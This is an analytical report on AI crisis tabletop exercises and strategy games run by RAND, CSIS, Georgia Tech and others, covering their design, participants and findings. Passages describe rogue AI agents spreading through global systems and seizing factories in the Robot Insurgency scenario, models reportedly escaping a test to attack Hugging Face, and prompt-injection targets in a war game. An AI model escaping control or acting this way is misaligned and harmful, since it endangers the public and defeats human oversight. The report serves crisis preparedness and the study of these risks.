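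The scenario began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure followed, then the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence. The teams, representing agencies that wanted different things, had to decide how to verify the intelligence, respond proportionately and contain the danger. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. IST concluded that current ways of responding to crises may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats.

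Huang's remark is a good reason to look for missing plans, but it is weak evidence that none exist, because somebody playing the CIA does not necessarily know the real CIA's plans. IST's account comes from the organisers themselves and includes no test of what participants knew before and after the exercise. IST said the discussions would inform its research on loss of control. One of the two hosts, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, later co-wrote *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report on warning signs of loss of control (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). Having a contributor and a subject in common does not establish that the exercise affected the report.

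Four days before the IST session, Georgia Tech piloted a half-day simulation for its faculty. Its AI Safety Initiative designed the exercise with the university's Model UN club, and participants represented governments, international organisations and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They received technical information through a stream of invented press releases and intelligence reports on advances in AI, a possible biological attack, cyberattacks and growing international tension. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* reports two surprising moves. When a preliminary World Health Organization report described AI-enabled pathogens spreading across Central Asia, the player representing China closed the country's borders and brought back pandemic lockdowns, causing confusion and economic instability elsewhere. As tension over Taiwan rose, the player representing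 OpenAI pushed for military contracts with the slogan "A free Taiwan is a fee Taiwan."

The extreme move shows what one participant at an American university thought China would do, or found interesting to try. Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation, said "There's just no way I could have predicted that response," but he gave the move too much weight when he added that it reveals a lot about how unprepared countries might react. A specialist on China could have said whether the government would really act that way, and a discussion between the specialist and the participant might have taught the group more than the move did. The contract pitch was more useful because it led to a closing discussion of how the profit motive might distort access to information and speed up an arms race. Georgia Tech left the pitch out of a later version of its article, so that version describes the discussion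 without explaining what prompted it.

The Georgia Tech pilot brought together people from different academic disciplines rather than officials and engineers. Participants said they valued the range of views, and one, an undergraduate researcher, praised the different disciplines' perspectives on AI. But an academic playing OpenAI cannot tell an academic playing a government what OpenAI's engineers could do. An exercise meant to close the gap between developers and officials has to include at least some actual developers and officials.

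### Rank, preparation and secrecy

In April 2026 the US Army invited 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon for half a day, according to its *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Executives this senior have the authority to promise on the spot that their company will share its records, but they may know less about those records than an engineer three levels below them.

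If both attend, the engineer may keep quiet in front of the boss. *Human-AI teaming*, a review of research on medical teams, notes that hierarchical groups can have difficulty drawing on what individual members know. It also describes a vicious circle in which members repeat and confirm facts they all know, while a fact that only one person knows gets no support. A facilitator can interrupt this by having everyone write down one fact they think the others don't know, and by calling on the most junior people first.

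The choice of participants also depends on the exercise's purpose. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND drew the 119 participants in ten of its exercises from senior officials, analysts and subject experts.

Preparation has to be long enough to cover the basics. If officials first hear what an open-weight model is during the second turn, they will spend that turn on vocabulary. Busy people often ignore reading sent in advance, so IST was sensible to begin with its research. But a ministry that receives the scenario a month early may send someone with an agreed departmental position, and the group will then hear that position instead of the official's own thinking. Organisers can send the technical background early and keep the scenario's events secret until the day.

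Experts also need to prepare. The engineer should practise explaining the attack in two minutes to somebody who has never written a program.

Confidentiality rules affect what people will admit. Many policy meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. An official can then admit that she doesn't know whether her ministry may order a shutdown without being named as the source. The rule protects an engineer less, because if a competitor or regulator is in the room, news of a weakness in the model can hurt the company even if nobody names the speaker. The company can instead describe the weakness beforehand to the facilitator, who gives a similar weakness to a fictional company's product in the exercise.

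Keeping an exercise secret limits what outsiders can learn from it. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that CISA did not publicly disclose the incident it simulated in its first AI exercise. Secrecy may have made the participating companies more candid, but it also stops outsiders from judging whether the scenario was realistic.

### Why working together might produce shared understanding

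The best-known explanation comes from research on teams. In psychology, a mental model is a person's picture of how something works, which they use to predict what will happen. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, argued that team members coordinate well when their pictures are similar. Bisbey et al. give the example of surgeons and nurses who anticipate each other's needs and know whom to turn to when there is a problem. In the bank attack, an official with a good picture of how the AI model works would expect the attackers to switch to an open-weight model, and would ask about that before ordering a shutdown.

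Much of the evidence comes from students. Mathieu, Goodwin and colleagues (2000), in *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance*, tested 56 pairs of undergraduates on a combat flight simulator and found that pairs with more similar mental models worked together and performed better. Lim and Klein (2006) said that most studies had been done in laboratories, and carried out one in the field. Similarity may be the wrong goal. In *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, 45 three-person teams flew simulated helicopter missions, and the accuracy of their mental models predicted how well they coordinated, but the similarity did not. Organisers therefore have reason to use the debrief to correct mistaken beliefs, even those that all participants share.

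Officials do not need to learn everything an engineer knows. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that groups have a "transactive memory", which works much like linked computers, with each member keeping a directory of what the others know. He lists three processes that make it work: learning who knows what, deciding who should remember which information, and planning how to find it again. An official who learns during an exercise that the company keeps records of every request, and which engineer can search them, knows whom to ask without learning how the search works.

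Wegner and colleagues tested the idea on 59 dating couples. Participants worked with their partner or with a stranger, and each pair tried to remember 64 items from subjects such as science, food and television. The experimenters told some pairs which subjects each person was responsible for.

| | Items remembered, no responsibilities assigned | Items remembered, responsibilities assigned |
|---|---|---|
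| Own partner | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Stranger | 27.6 | 30.1 |

Couples remembered trivia better than strangers when left alone, but much worse when the experimenters imposed a division of work, probably because it clashed with the one they already had. Organisers should therefore begin an exercise for people who have never met by telling them who is responsible for what, but be slower to reassign jobs within an established crisis team. The finding is only a useful hint, because remembering trivia is very different from deciding whether to close a payment system.

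Practising together seems to help groups build transactive memory, a shared knowledge of who knows what. Liang et al. trained some people in groups and others individually to assemble radios, and a week later had everyone build one in a group of three. People who had trained with their groupmates remembered more of the procedure and built better radios, mainly because of this shared knowledge. However, Chou, Lin and Chou followed 98 undergraduates and found no significant relationship between transactive memory and team performance.

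Reviews of many studies give steadier estimates. Grote and Kozlowski report average correlations with team performance of 0.44 for transactive memory and 0.32 for shared mental models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These figures come from *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2010), which pooled 65 studies. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) later combined 107 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.35 for the two together, which corresponds to about 12 percent of the variation in performance. The correlation does not prove that understanding causes success, since teams that do well may also come to understand each other better.

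Niler and colleagues also found that the correlation rose to 0.41 in teams that depend heavily on outsiders, as any government facing an AI incident would, but was not reliably stronger in teams that mix professions. The case for bringing officials and engineers together therefore rests more on what each group lacks than on evidence that mixed teams get extra benefit from this kind of knowledge.

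People can also cooperate with little shared understanding. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum in California whose scientists relied on amateur collectors. Both groups used maps with the same outline of the state, but the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, while the scientists' showed ecological zones. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, which different groups can use for their own purposes while still recognising them as the same thing. The paper is a historical case study, so it shows that such cooperation is possible, but not that adding a shared document will improve an exercise.

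A shared document is still easy enough to try. In the bank attack scenario, the attack takes about six hours to spread from one bank to the next. The facilitator could put a decision list on the wall at eight in the morning, just after the fourth bank goes down, and let everyone correct it.

| Decision | Who can take it | Latest time | What the group still needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block certain kinds of request | The AI company | 2 p.m. | Would the block affect hospitals? |
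| Order a full shutdown | Unclear | 2 p.m. | Does any minister have this power? |
| Close the payment network | The central bank | 2 p.m. | How long can shops and employers manage without it? |

The engineer offers 2 p.m. as an estimate of how fast the model works, while the official reads it as the deadline for a signature. They can use the list without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but they have to discuss what the time means. If the estimate could be wrong by three hours in either direction, an order signed at noon might come an hour too late.

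## Crisis meetings played by senior officials

When the group facing the bank attack drew up its decision list, nobody knew whether any minister had the power to order a full shutdown. In a real emergency, that question would soon go to a cabinet meeting, where a dozen busy people have an hour or two to agree on advice for the head of government. RAND runs a tabletop exercise called "Day After" that imitates such a meeting. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the organization has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI.

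### Two hours and two turns

A session lasts two hours and takes ten to sixteen people, who need no preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the procedure in detail. Participants usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet members and agency heads who advise the president in a security crisis. RAND asks for only "light roleplay", so whoever plays the treasury secretary defends the treasury's interests without imitating any real secretary. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the real committee, and can therefore demand a recommendation or cut short a digression without stepping out of the role.

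Turn one opens with an expert briefing participants on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and taking their questions. The chair then leads a discussion of the government's goals, its options and their possible consequences. The organisers provide courses of action, supposedly drafted by the participants' "staffs", so participants do not have to invent every option. They finish by making a recommendation to the president.

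In turn two the crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it moves in an unexpected direction instead. The expert gives a second briefing and the group debates again. Before the session closes, the chair asks participants to judge their first decision given what they now know. Some sessions add "backcasting", in which participants work backwards from the crisis and discuss what earlier action could have prevented it or limited the damage.

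The bank attack would fit this format well, with the switch to an open-weight model as turn two. Looking back, the finance minister might say that the group spent all its time on the AI company and none on getting the other banks to disconnect. Backcasting could then produce a practical measure, such as a rule agreed a year earlier on who can order a bank to disconnect and who pays for the lost business.

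RAND writes both turns beforehand, so the group's advice in turn one does not change what happens in turn two. The organisers therefore don't have to adjudicate, and different groups are easier to compare because they all face the same events. But participants never see the results of their decisions. A group that has ordered every bank to disconnect may reasonably wonder why this had no effect on the attack.

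The short session also limits discussion. If each briefing takes fifteen minutes, fourteen participants have about six minutes each to speak, which is not enough to settle a point of law or design a technical fix. RAND accepted this limit because it wanted to repeat the exercises with many groups and hear from people with varied experience. In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people per run.

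A notetaker records the judgements that the group's advice depends on, the capabilities that participants wish the government had, and the playbooks they want written. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs, so the findings depend on what the notetakers write down and how the analysts interpret it.

Smith and colleagues start from a crisis because they think the US government will probably make AGI policy mainly in response to particular incidents rather than in advance. They expect this because AGI's effects could be enormous, but nobody can say what form they will take. Someone who expects governments to act sooner can still use the format, because its main products are lists of things to prepare. But the starting point does affect what goes on those lists, as the Robot Insurgency exercise illustrates.

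### From nuclear weapons to computer networks

RAND first used the format to study the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises with more than 200 participants from government agencies, Congress, the armed forces, the press and research organisations. Each series began with a different nuclear crisis and ended in a report to a hypothetical president. Comparing the series showed that participants mostly wanted to stay out of the crises in the former Soviet Union and South Asia, but mostly favoured military action in Korea and the Middle East, where they saw larger American interests at stake.

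In 1995 RAND turned to cyberattacks, which were then as unfamiliar to most officials as AI agents are now. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) report running six versions of one exercise in five months with senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries. The scenario was a conflict with Iran around the year 2000, during which information systems in the United States began to fail. Molander and colleagues thought the format suited the subject because policymakers needed to learn the basics of a new, technical field quickly.

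Participants in 1995 could not easily distinguish an attack from an accident, a system failure or a prank, so they could not tell the president whether the country was under attack or by whom. Participants in the AI exercises had the same problem thirty years later.

They also tended to take the threat more seriously as they learned about and debated it, according to RAND's summary, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*. Molander and colleagues noticed the same change in themselves. The participants may simply have been learning, since cyberattacks did become a serious problem. But the vividness that worried Parson could have had the same effect.

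### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published its after-action report that October. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit computer-controlled systems in the United States, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The government is considering shutting down digital systems to contain the damage and taking military action against states that may be involved.

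Turn two takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

In turn one, participants' advice depended on who they thought the attacker was.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | China's part in it |
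|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise quickly, to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition. | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent can spread. | Essential partner |

Participants regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation. If the group wrongly blamed China for an AI agent's actions, it might start a war with the country whose help it most needed, and the agents would keep spreading in the meantime. If it wrongly blamed an AI agent for a Chinese attack, it might share details of its defences with China.

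The choice may be less stark than participants thought. Governments often talk to rivals they are preparing to fight, and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 to make that easier. A president could put forces on alert and telephone Beijing on the same morning. Participants in all four runs wanted a similar back channel to China, set up before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI. A denial from Beijing would not by itself settle who was responsible, but Beijing could support it with technical evidence if the two sides had already agreed on what to exchange.

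Participants also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning measures worth taking regardless of who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have penetrated, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Cass-Beggs and da Mota used almost the same phrase for measures that help in most futures, but in the RAND exercise it meant only that a measure did not depend on the attacker's identity. A government could still regret taking such a measure. For example, isolating a data centre on a false suspicion would needlessly cut off the hospitals and shops that relied on it.

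In every run, participants wanted to shut down the systems most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were vulnerable or who could switch them off. Having no better list of what to protect, they used the Department of Homeland Security's official sectors of critical infrastructure, but a sector such as energy is far too broad to shut down. Foreign companies make many of the robots, so the government would also need their help. Some participants proposed physical off switches, presumably because a hijacked machine might ignore a command sent over the network. Discussions in two of the runs also raised concerns about security and civil rights. A hacker, or a government that wanted to stop a protest, could misuse a switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot.

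Participants in 1995 broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence. A shutdown may reasonably seem more appealing when a robot is killing pedestrians. But RAND's scenario told the 2025 participants that the government was already considering a shutdown, so their interest in one is weak evidence that officials would think of it unprompted. Their uncertainty about how to carry one out is more informative, because the scenario did not require them to be uncertain.

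The same caution applies to the finding that Smith and colleagues put first, that the government must be able to identify an attacker quickly. RAND had hidden the attacker's identity and made this uncertainty the first topic for discussion. Smith and colleagues suggest letting participants in future runs trace the attack, which would be a good test. If those groups still cannot agree on a response, faster tracing is worth less than the first four runs suggest.

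Participants also wanted a way to tell whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on somebody's orders, because knowing where an attack came from may not be enough. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face later provided a real example. Investigators who traced it to OpenAI's models would still have needed to learn that the models had escaped from a test and that nobody had ordered the attack.

By turn two, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. They considered counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, a last resort that people in Ottawa had also considered when discussing a rogue superintelligence. They wanted to understand the agents' motives in order to communicate with them. In two runs, some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous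 machines as a form of civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

All four groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Participants in only one group pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks this coordination would rely on. The other three groups seem to have made plans they might have been unable to carry out. Organisers can guard against this by assigning one participant to ask how each order would physically reach the people who have to carry it out.

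In every run, some participants also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and wanted a playbook for continuing AI development during an attack. Defensive AI runs in data centres too, so a government that isolates every suspicious data centre could switch off its own defence, unless the playbook says which centres must stay connected.

Participants asked for many things, including backup systems for finance, food and health care, ways to deter other countries from exploiting the chaos, and rules of engagement for fighting an autonomous machine. None of these requests would change how companies train AI models or test them before release. This is probably because play starts the day after the disaster, when participants have just failed to stop an attack and so ask for better ways to stop attacks. Organisers could correct this during backcasting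 by asking specifically what the developer could have done a year earlier.

### How many of the players were officials

RAND's exercises imitate meetings of senior officials, but most of the people in the Robot Insurgency runs were researchers.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
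| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of them were in the last run. The third run had one official and nine junior analysts. When Smith and colleagues write that participants wanted something, they are therefore often describing what analysts thought a cabinet member would want. The officials who took part were well qualified. Some former officials had been deputy secretaries, and in two runs principals played roles they had direct experience of.

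The uneven mixture allows a rough check on the findings, because any concern that came up in all four runs came up both among the 11 officials in the last run and in groups made up mostly of analysts. Uncertainty about the attacker, fear of further attacks and doubts about shutdowns came up in all four. The public's reaction came up in only two runs, which Smith and colleagues do not identify, so the officials may never have mentioned it. There were also only four runs, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between them.

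RAND deliberately mixed policymakers with and without technical expertise in AI, and added analysts from universities and think tanks. Smith and colleagues mention no participants from AI companies. That is unfortunate, because many participants observed that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector and that the government might need to partner with AI labs to analyse a rogue model quickly. An engineer from one of those labs could have told them how long the analysis would take and whether the company would hand over the model without a court order.

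### RAND's other scenarios

In Two Moonshots, an exercise RAND ran six times, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion trying to build AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants had to judge whether such technical claims were true. That judgment is awkward for a cabinet because the company is the best source of information about its own model and also wants the government's help.

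Participants' advice depended heavily on what they believed about AGI. Some thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage, and they wanted to move fast even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Others worried more about safety and would have given up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants also disagreed about how much time the government had, because they defined AGI differently.

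Organisers could normally prevent such confusion by providing a definition, but in this scenario the ambiguity is part of the problem participants face, because a real company would choose its own threshold and announce that it had crossed it. The chair can instead ask each participant before the vote what they think the company's model can do.

Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Their willingness to go further and risk destabilizing relations with China depended on how much they thought a country would gain by reaching AGI first.

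In the Viral Uplift scenario, a virus that AI helped create is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and governments and other groups then race to obtain similar weapons. In the ten exercises that Shenk and colleagues ran, the 119 participants disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them. Watching particular people works best when the dangerous groups are few and known. If almost anyone could become dangerous with help from an AI model, restricting the model becomes more attractive, although this would also burden scientists and companies.

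Participants gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. An early warning system would be useful even without a threat from AI because it would also detect natural outbreaks, which makes it a "no regrets" measure in Cass-Beggs and da Mota's sense. Restrictions on AI models are harder to justify because their value depends on how much AI adds to the threat, which participants could not agree on.

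RAND's series also includes Cyber Surprise, which Girven listed in 2025 among the scenarios due to have their own reports. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) describes a later scenario in which players took the roles of business and civil society leaders rather than government officials. These leaders cannot order a shutdown, but an insurer can refuse to cover a company that uses an unsafe model, and a hospital chain can stop buying the model.

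In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) propose steps these groups could take now. Insurers, investors and large customers could make safety a condition of doing business. A small firm could name an executive responsible for its use of AI, list where it uses AI, and make sure a person can override the AI in important decisions. Cibralic and colleagues drew on published research, interviews and five RAND tabletop exercises. Their proposals are sensible, but any of them could have come from an interview, so they are poor evidence of what the exercises contributed.

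### Cabinet exercises in three European countries

RAND Europe also ran exercises in this format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, together with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. The sessions involved 45 to 60 officials in total, compared with 17 in the Robot Insurgency runs, so they are better evidence of how officials think, though not of how officials and AI developers work together.

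The scenario centred on FlowGPT, a fictional frontier AI model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In turn two, a competing open-weight model appeared that was just as capable and had few safety constraints.

FlowGPT's link to the state makes this a cleverer scenario than an attack through a foreign company's product, because it creates a conflict inside the government as well as between the government and the criminals. In turn one the government has some power over the developer because it provides money and political support. But using that power means admitting that it backed a dangerous product and damaging a company it had treated as a national asset, so a cabinet could easily persuade itself that the problem was smaller than it looked.

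Once the open-weight rival appears, threatening to withdraw FlowGPT's funding no longer helps the cabinet, because the criminals don't need FlowGPT. Participants had suggested protecting vulnerable systems through measures ranging from restricting access to the model to staging mock attacks on critical systems to find their weaknesses. Restricting FlowGPT achieves little once an equally capable model is freely available, whereas repairing a weakness protects against both models. A cabinet that focused only on the developer in turn one would therefore have little protection in turn two.

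The lag AISI measured between closed and open-weight models suggests that the second turn is somewhat harsher than reality, but an exactly equal rival is plausible if several months pass between turns. The difference hardly matters for a government that needs a year to repair its computer systems.

The officials disagreed about when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. Without an agreed threshold, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A threshold could be as simple as three large banks out of action for six hours. Criminals could stay below any fixed threshold, for example by knocking out two banks a week, so the rule should also let somebody declare a crisis on their own judgement.

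Officials could not reliably assess FlowGPT's risks themselves and had to depend on the developer's assessment, which might be biased. The American participants in Two Moonshots had a similar difficulty with a company that claimed to have built AGI. That company was seeking support, so it had a reason to exaggerate what its model could do, whereas FlowGPT's developer faced restrictions and would probably play down the danger.

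Participants also disagreed about how widely to share intelligence about the threat. Some of the options would have limited it to a small circle of trusted countries, while others would have shared it widely, even with potential adversaries. Wide sharing helps more victims defend themselves, since criminals attack countries regardless of alliances, but it also reveals to hostile governments which weaknesses the criminals have found. A government could share the fix for a weakness with everyone and the details of how it learned about the attack only with its allies, though a skilled attacker can often work out the weakness from the fix.

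Shamir and colleagues list six priorities from the discussions. The last column of the table applies the facts of the scenario to each priority and does not report the participants' judgements.

| Priority | What went wrong in the exercise | Would it help against the open-weight rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in advance on when an AI incident is a national crisis | Officials debated what they were facing. | Yes |
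| Review how exposed critical systems are to AI-enabled attacks | Agencies could not tell what to protect first. | Yes, because a repaired system resists both models |
| Build an independent ability to evaluate AI models | The government had only the developer's account. | Yes, and testing is easier because anyone can download the model |
| Plan targeted crisis communications | Broad warnings and silence were both less useful than specific advice to those most exposed. | Yes |
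| Set up international arrangements that can start quickly | Negotiations were too slow. | Partly, because countries might limit later releases but could not recall existing copies |
| Arrange a regular flow of information from developers | The government knew only what the developer chose to share. | Very little, because the developer cannot see what people do with their own copies |

Participants saw public funding and procurement as ways to obtain more information from developers. Public money had made FlowGPT politically hard to restrict, but the government could also have used it to make supervision easier by requiring information in the original contract. Without such a requirement, the government has to bargain for that information once the crisis begins.

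Participants spent part of the discussion on how to use the crisis to secure money and political support for lasting preparations. This is realistic, since governments often find money after a disaster that they could not find before. But a cabinet in a hurry may buy whatever is available. Writing a list of priorities after an exercise takes little effort and helps guard against this.

### A war game for members of Congress

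Legislators rarely sit in crisis cabinets, so an exercise for them can concentrate on the laws and budgets that determine a cabinet's powers and resources. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a game about Chinese cyberattacks that members of the House played on 21 July 2026. CSIS ran it for the committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. A bipartisan group played the American government against an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, which CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

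The scenario is set in the summer of 2027. Chinese forces are in effect quarantining Taiwan, and American intelligence has detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the US military would need to send help. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional (ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads). The rest involved AI or the data it relies on, such as logistics software, sensors, and hidden instructions that trick an AI system into misbehaving. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

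In the first move the members spread their tokens across old and new targets, while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. The members then protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with terminals. In the third move it attacked undefended AI systems that forecast demand and schedule cargo, shifting its aim from stopping shipments to corrupting the information people use to plan them.

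In this game, the members' choices affected what happened next, unlike in RAND's exercise, where the second turn is written in advance. A legislator who leaves commercial software undefended and then loses it will probably remember the lesson better than one who hears about it in a briefing. DiMolfetta also covered the game, but only CSIS's account describes the moves, and it does not assess what the members learned.

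Part of the result follows from the rules. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on every target. An attacker who sees this can put five on each of four targets and win all four, while the defender wins nothing. Game theorists call contests of this kind Colonel Blotto games, and an attacker who moves second can easily beat an evenly spread defence. CSIS reports that each defensive choice revealed the members' priorities, which let Red Kraken move towards whatever they had left unprotected. This is a useful lesson about defending many targets with a small budget, but it would apply to any competent opponent.

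CSIS goes further and says the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can imitate the Chinese government. It notes that Red Kraken's moves resembled real Chinese operations, such as attempts to break into IT suppliers' systems to reach their customers. But CSIS had trained the agent on records of Chinese operations, so some resemblance was to be expected. One game cannot establish that the Chinese government would make the same choices in a war over Taiwan, since those records include no comparable war.

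CSIS recommends that Congress give a law on sharing cyber threat information a long-term renewal instead of repeated short extensions. It also supports extending state and local cybersecurity grants until 2035, and suggests that these could include matching funds for ports. Congress can act on both recommendations itself, so they are more useful to a legislator than practice at placing tokens.

Its most original proposal is to test bills against an AI opponent during drafting. Before voting on a bill that requires ports to keep manual backup procedures, a committee could have the game run many times with and without the backups and compare how long the ports stay closed. Software makes that many runs practical. The comparison would still depend on how closely the agent resembles the real adversary, and CSIS has an interest in finding a close resemblance, since it recommends funding for such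 games and suggests think tanks like itself as partners. Congress could first ask CSIS to train the agent only on operations up to a certain year and compare the agent's choices with what Chinese hackers did afterward.

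## Strategy games with rules, teams and dice

In a strategy game, players see the consequences of their decisions over several simulated months or years. RAND, by contrast, writes the second turn of its crisis meetings in advance, so an official who recommends a shutdown never finds out whether it would have worked.

### How Intelligence Rising works

In Intelligence Rising, the game about an AI race, two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team commits to its moves without knowing the others', and the facilitator then works out the combined results.

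Each team makes two kinds of decision per turn. The first is a pair of "policy actions", which can be anything the players think of. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the limit of two makes attention scarce. A government team that wants to block chip exports, inspect a laboratory and open talks with Beijing has to drop one. Real governments can take more than two actions a year, but a president can think seriously about only a few.

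The second decision is how to divide the team's AI research. A technology tree determines which technologies a team needs before it can attempt others. In the 2020 version that Avin and colleagues describe, each organisation has a limited amount of "talent". It can spend talent on research, which opens up new parts of the tree, or on turning what it already has into products and capabilities. It can do either in public or in secret. The players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project.

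The facilitator also tracks each team's soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. Actions change these numbers, which help determine whether later actions succeed. The 2020 version added a measure of global instability called "world chaos", which captures the harmful side effects of AI, including the risk that hype distracts governments from problems such as climate change.

The rules include conditions for victory and loss, which are worth a designer's attention because they shape players' goals. If the first team to build the most advanced AI simply won, players would race regardless of how dangerous they thought it was. In the earlier free-form game, participants instead judged in the debrief how well each role had achieved its own goals.

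### One turn with numbers

The following example uses the published rules for the four teams, the two policy actions, the secret research and the one die per unit of talent. All amounts and odds are illustrative.

The Alphabet team has six units of talent and the Tencent team has five. Both want the next technology on the tree, AI agents that can do research by themselves. A team gets it if at least one of its dice shows a six. Before the turn, the player who runs Alphabet's AI lab suggests moving two units to safety research.

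| Chance that... | Neither company moves talent to safety | Only Alphabet moves two units | Both companies move two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet gets the technology | 67% | 52% | 52% |
| Tencent gets the technology | 60% | 60% | 42% |
| At least one of them gets it | 87% | 81% | 72% |
| Only Tencent gets it | 20% | 29% | 20% |

If Alphabet acts alone, the chance that somebody builds the agents falls by only six percentage points, while the chance that Tencent alone has them rises by nine, so even a cautious chief executive of Alphabet might refuse. If both companies move two units, the agents are less likely to be built this turn, and Tencent is no more likely than before to be the only company with them. But research can be secret, so neither company can see whether the other has kept its promise.

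The Chinese government secretly uses a policy action to try to steal Alphabet's research. Each side rolls a die and adds its cyber power, which is 4 for China and 3 for Alphabet. A tie goes to the defender, so the theft has a 58 percent chance of success. The American team has spent its first action on banning chip exports to China. It could spend its second on Alphabet's security, which would raise the company's cyber power to 5 and cut the chance of theft to 28 percent. But it doesn't know about the attempt, so it sends safety inspectors instead.

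Suppose Alphabet moves the two units anyway and fails to get the agents, Tencent secretly rolls a six, and the theft fails. The inspectors report that Alphabet is behaving responsibly. The American team begins the next turn pleased with Alphabet and unaware that Tencent is ahead.

*Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had made China more likely to invade Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. In a crisis meeting, somebody might have mentioned that risk among a dozen others, but here the players had to deal with it for the rest of the game. The value of the lesson depended on how well the moderator had judged Beijing's likely reaction.

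### What facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. An expert in eliciting judgements interviewed the three senior facilitators about what policymakers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how running the game had changed their own views. The results are therefore the facilitators' recollections rather than counts from the games.

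The facilitators most often saw a race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* quotes their finding that companies stress safety to governments but often give it a low priority internally. Governments that think they are losing the race sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. International agreements appear repeatedly and then come under strain. Cyberattacks and theft matter a great deal, and an unexpected crisis can change the course of the game.

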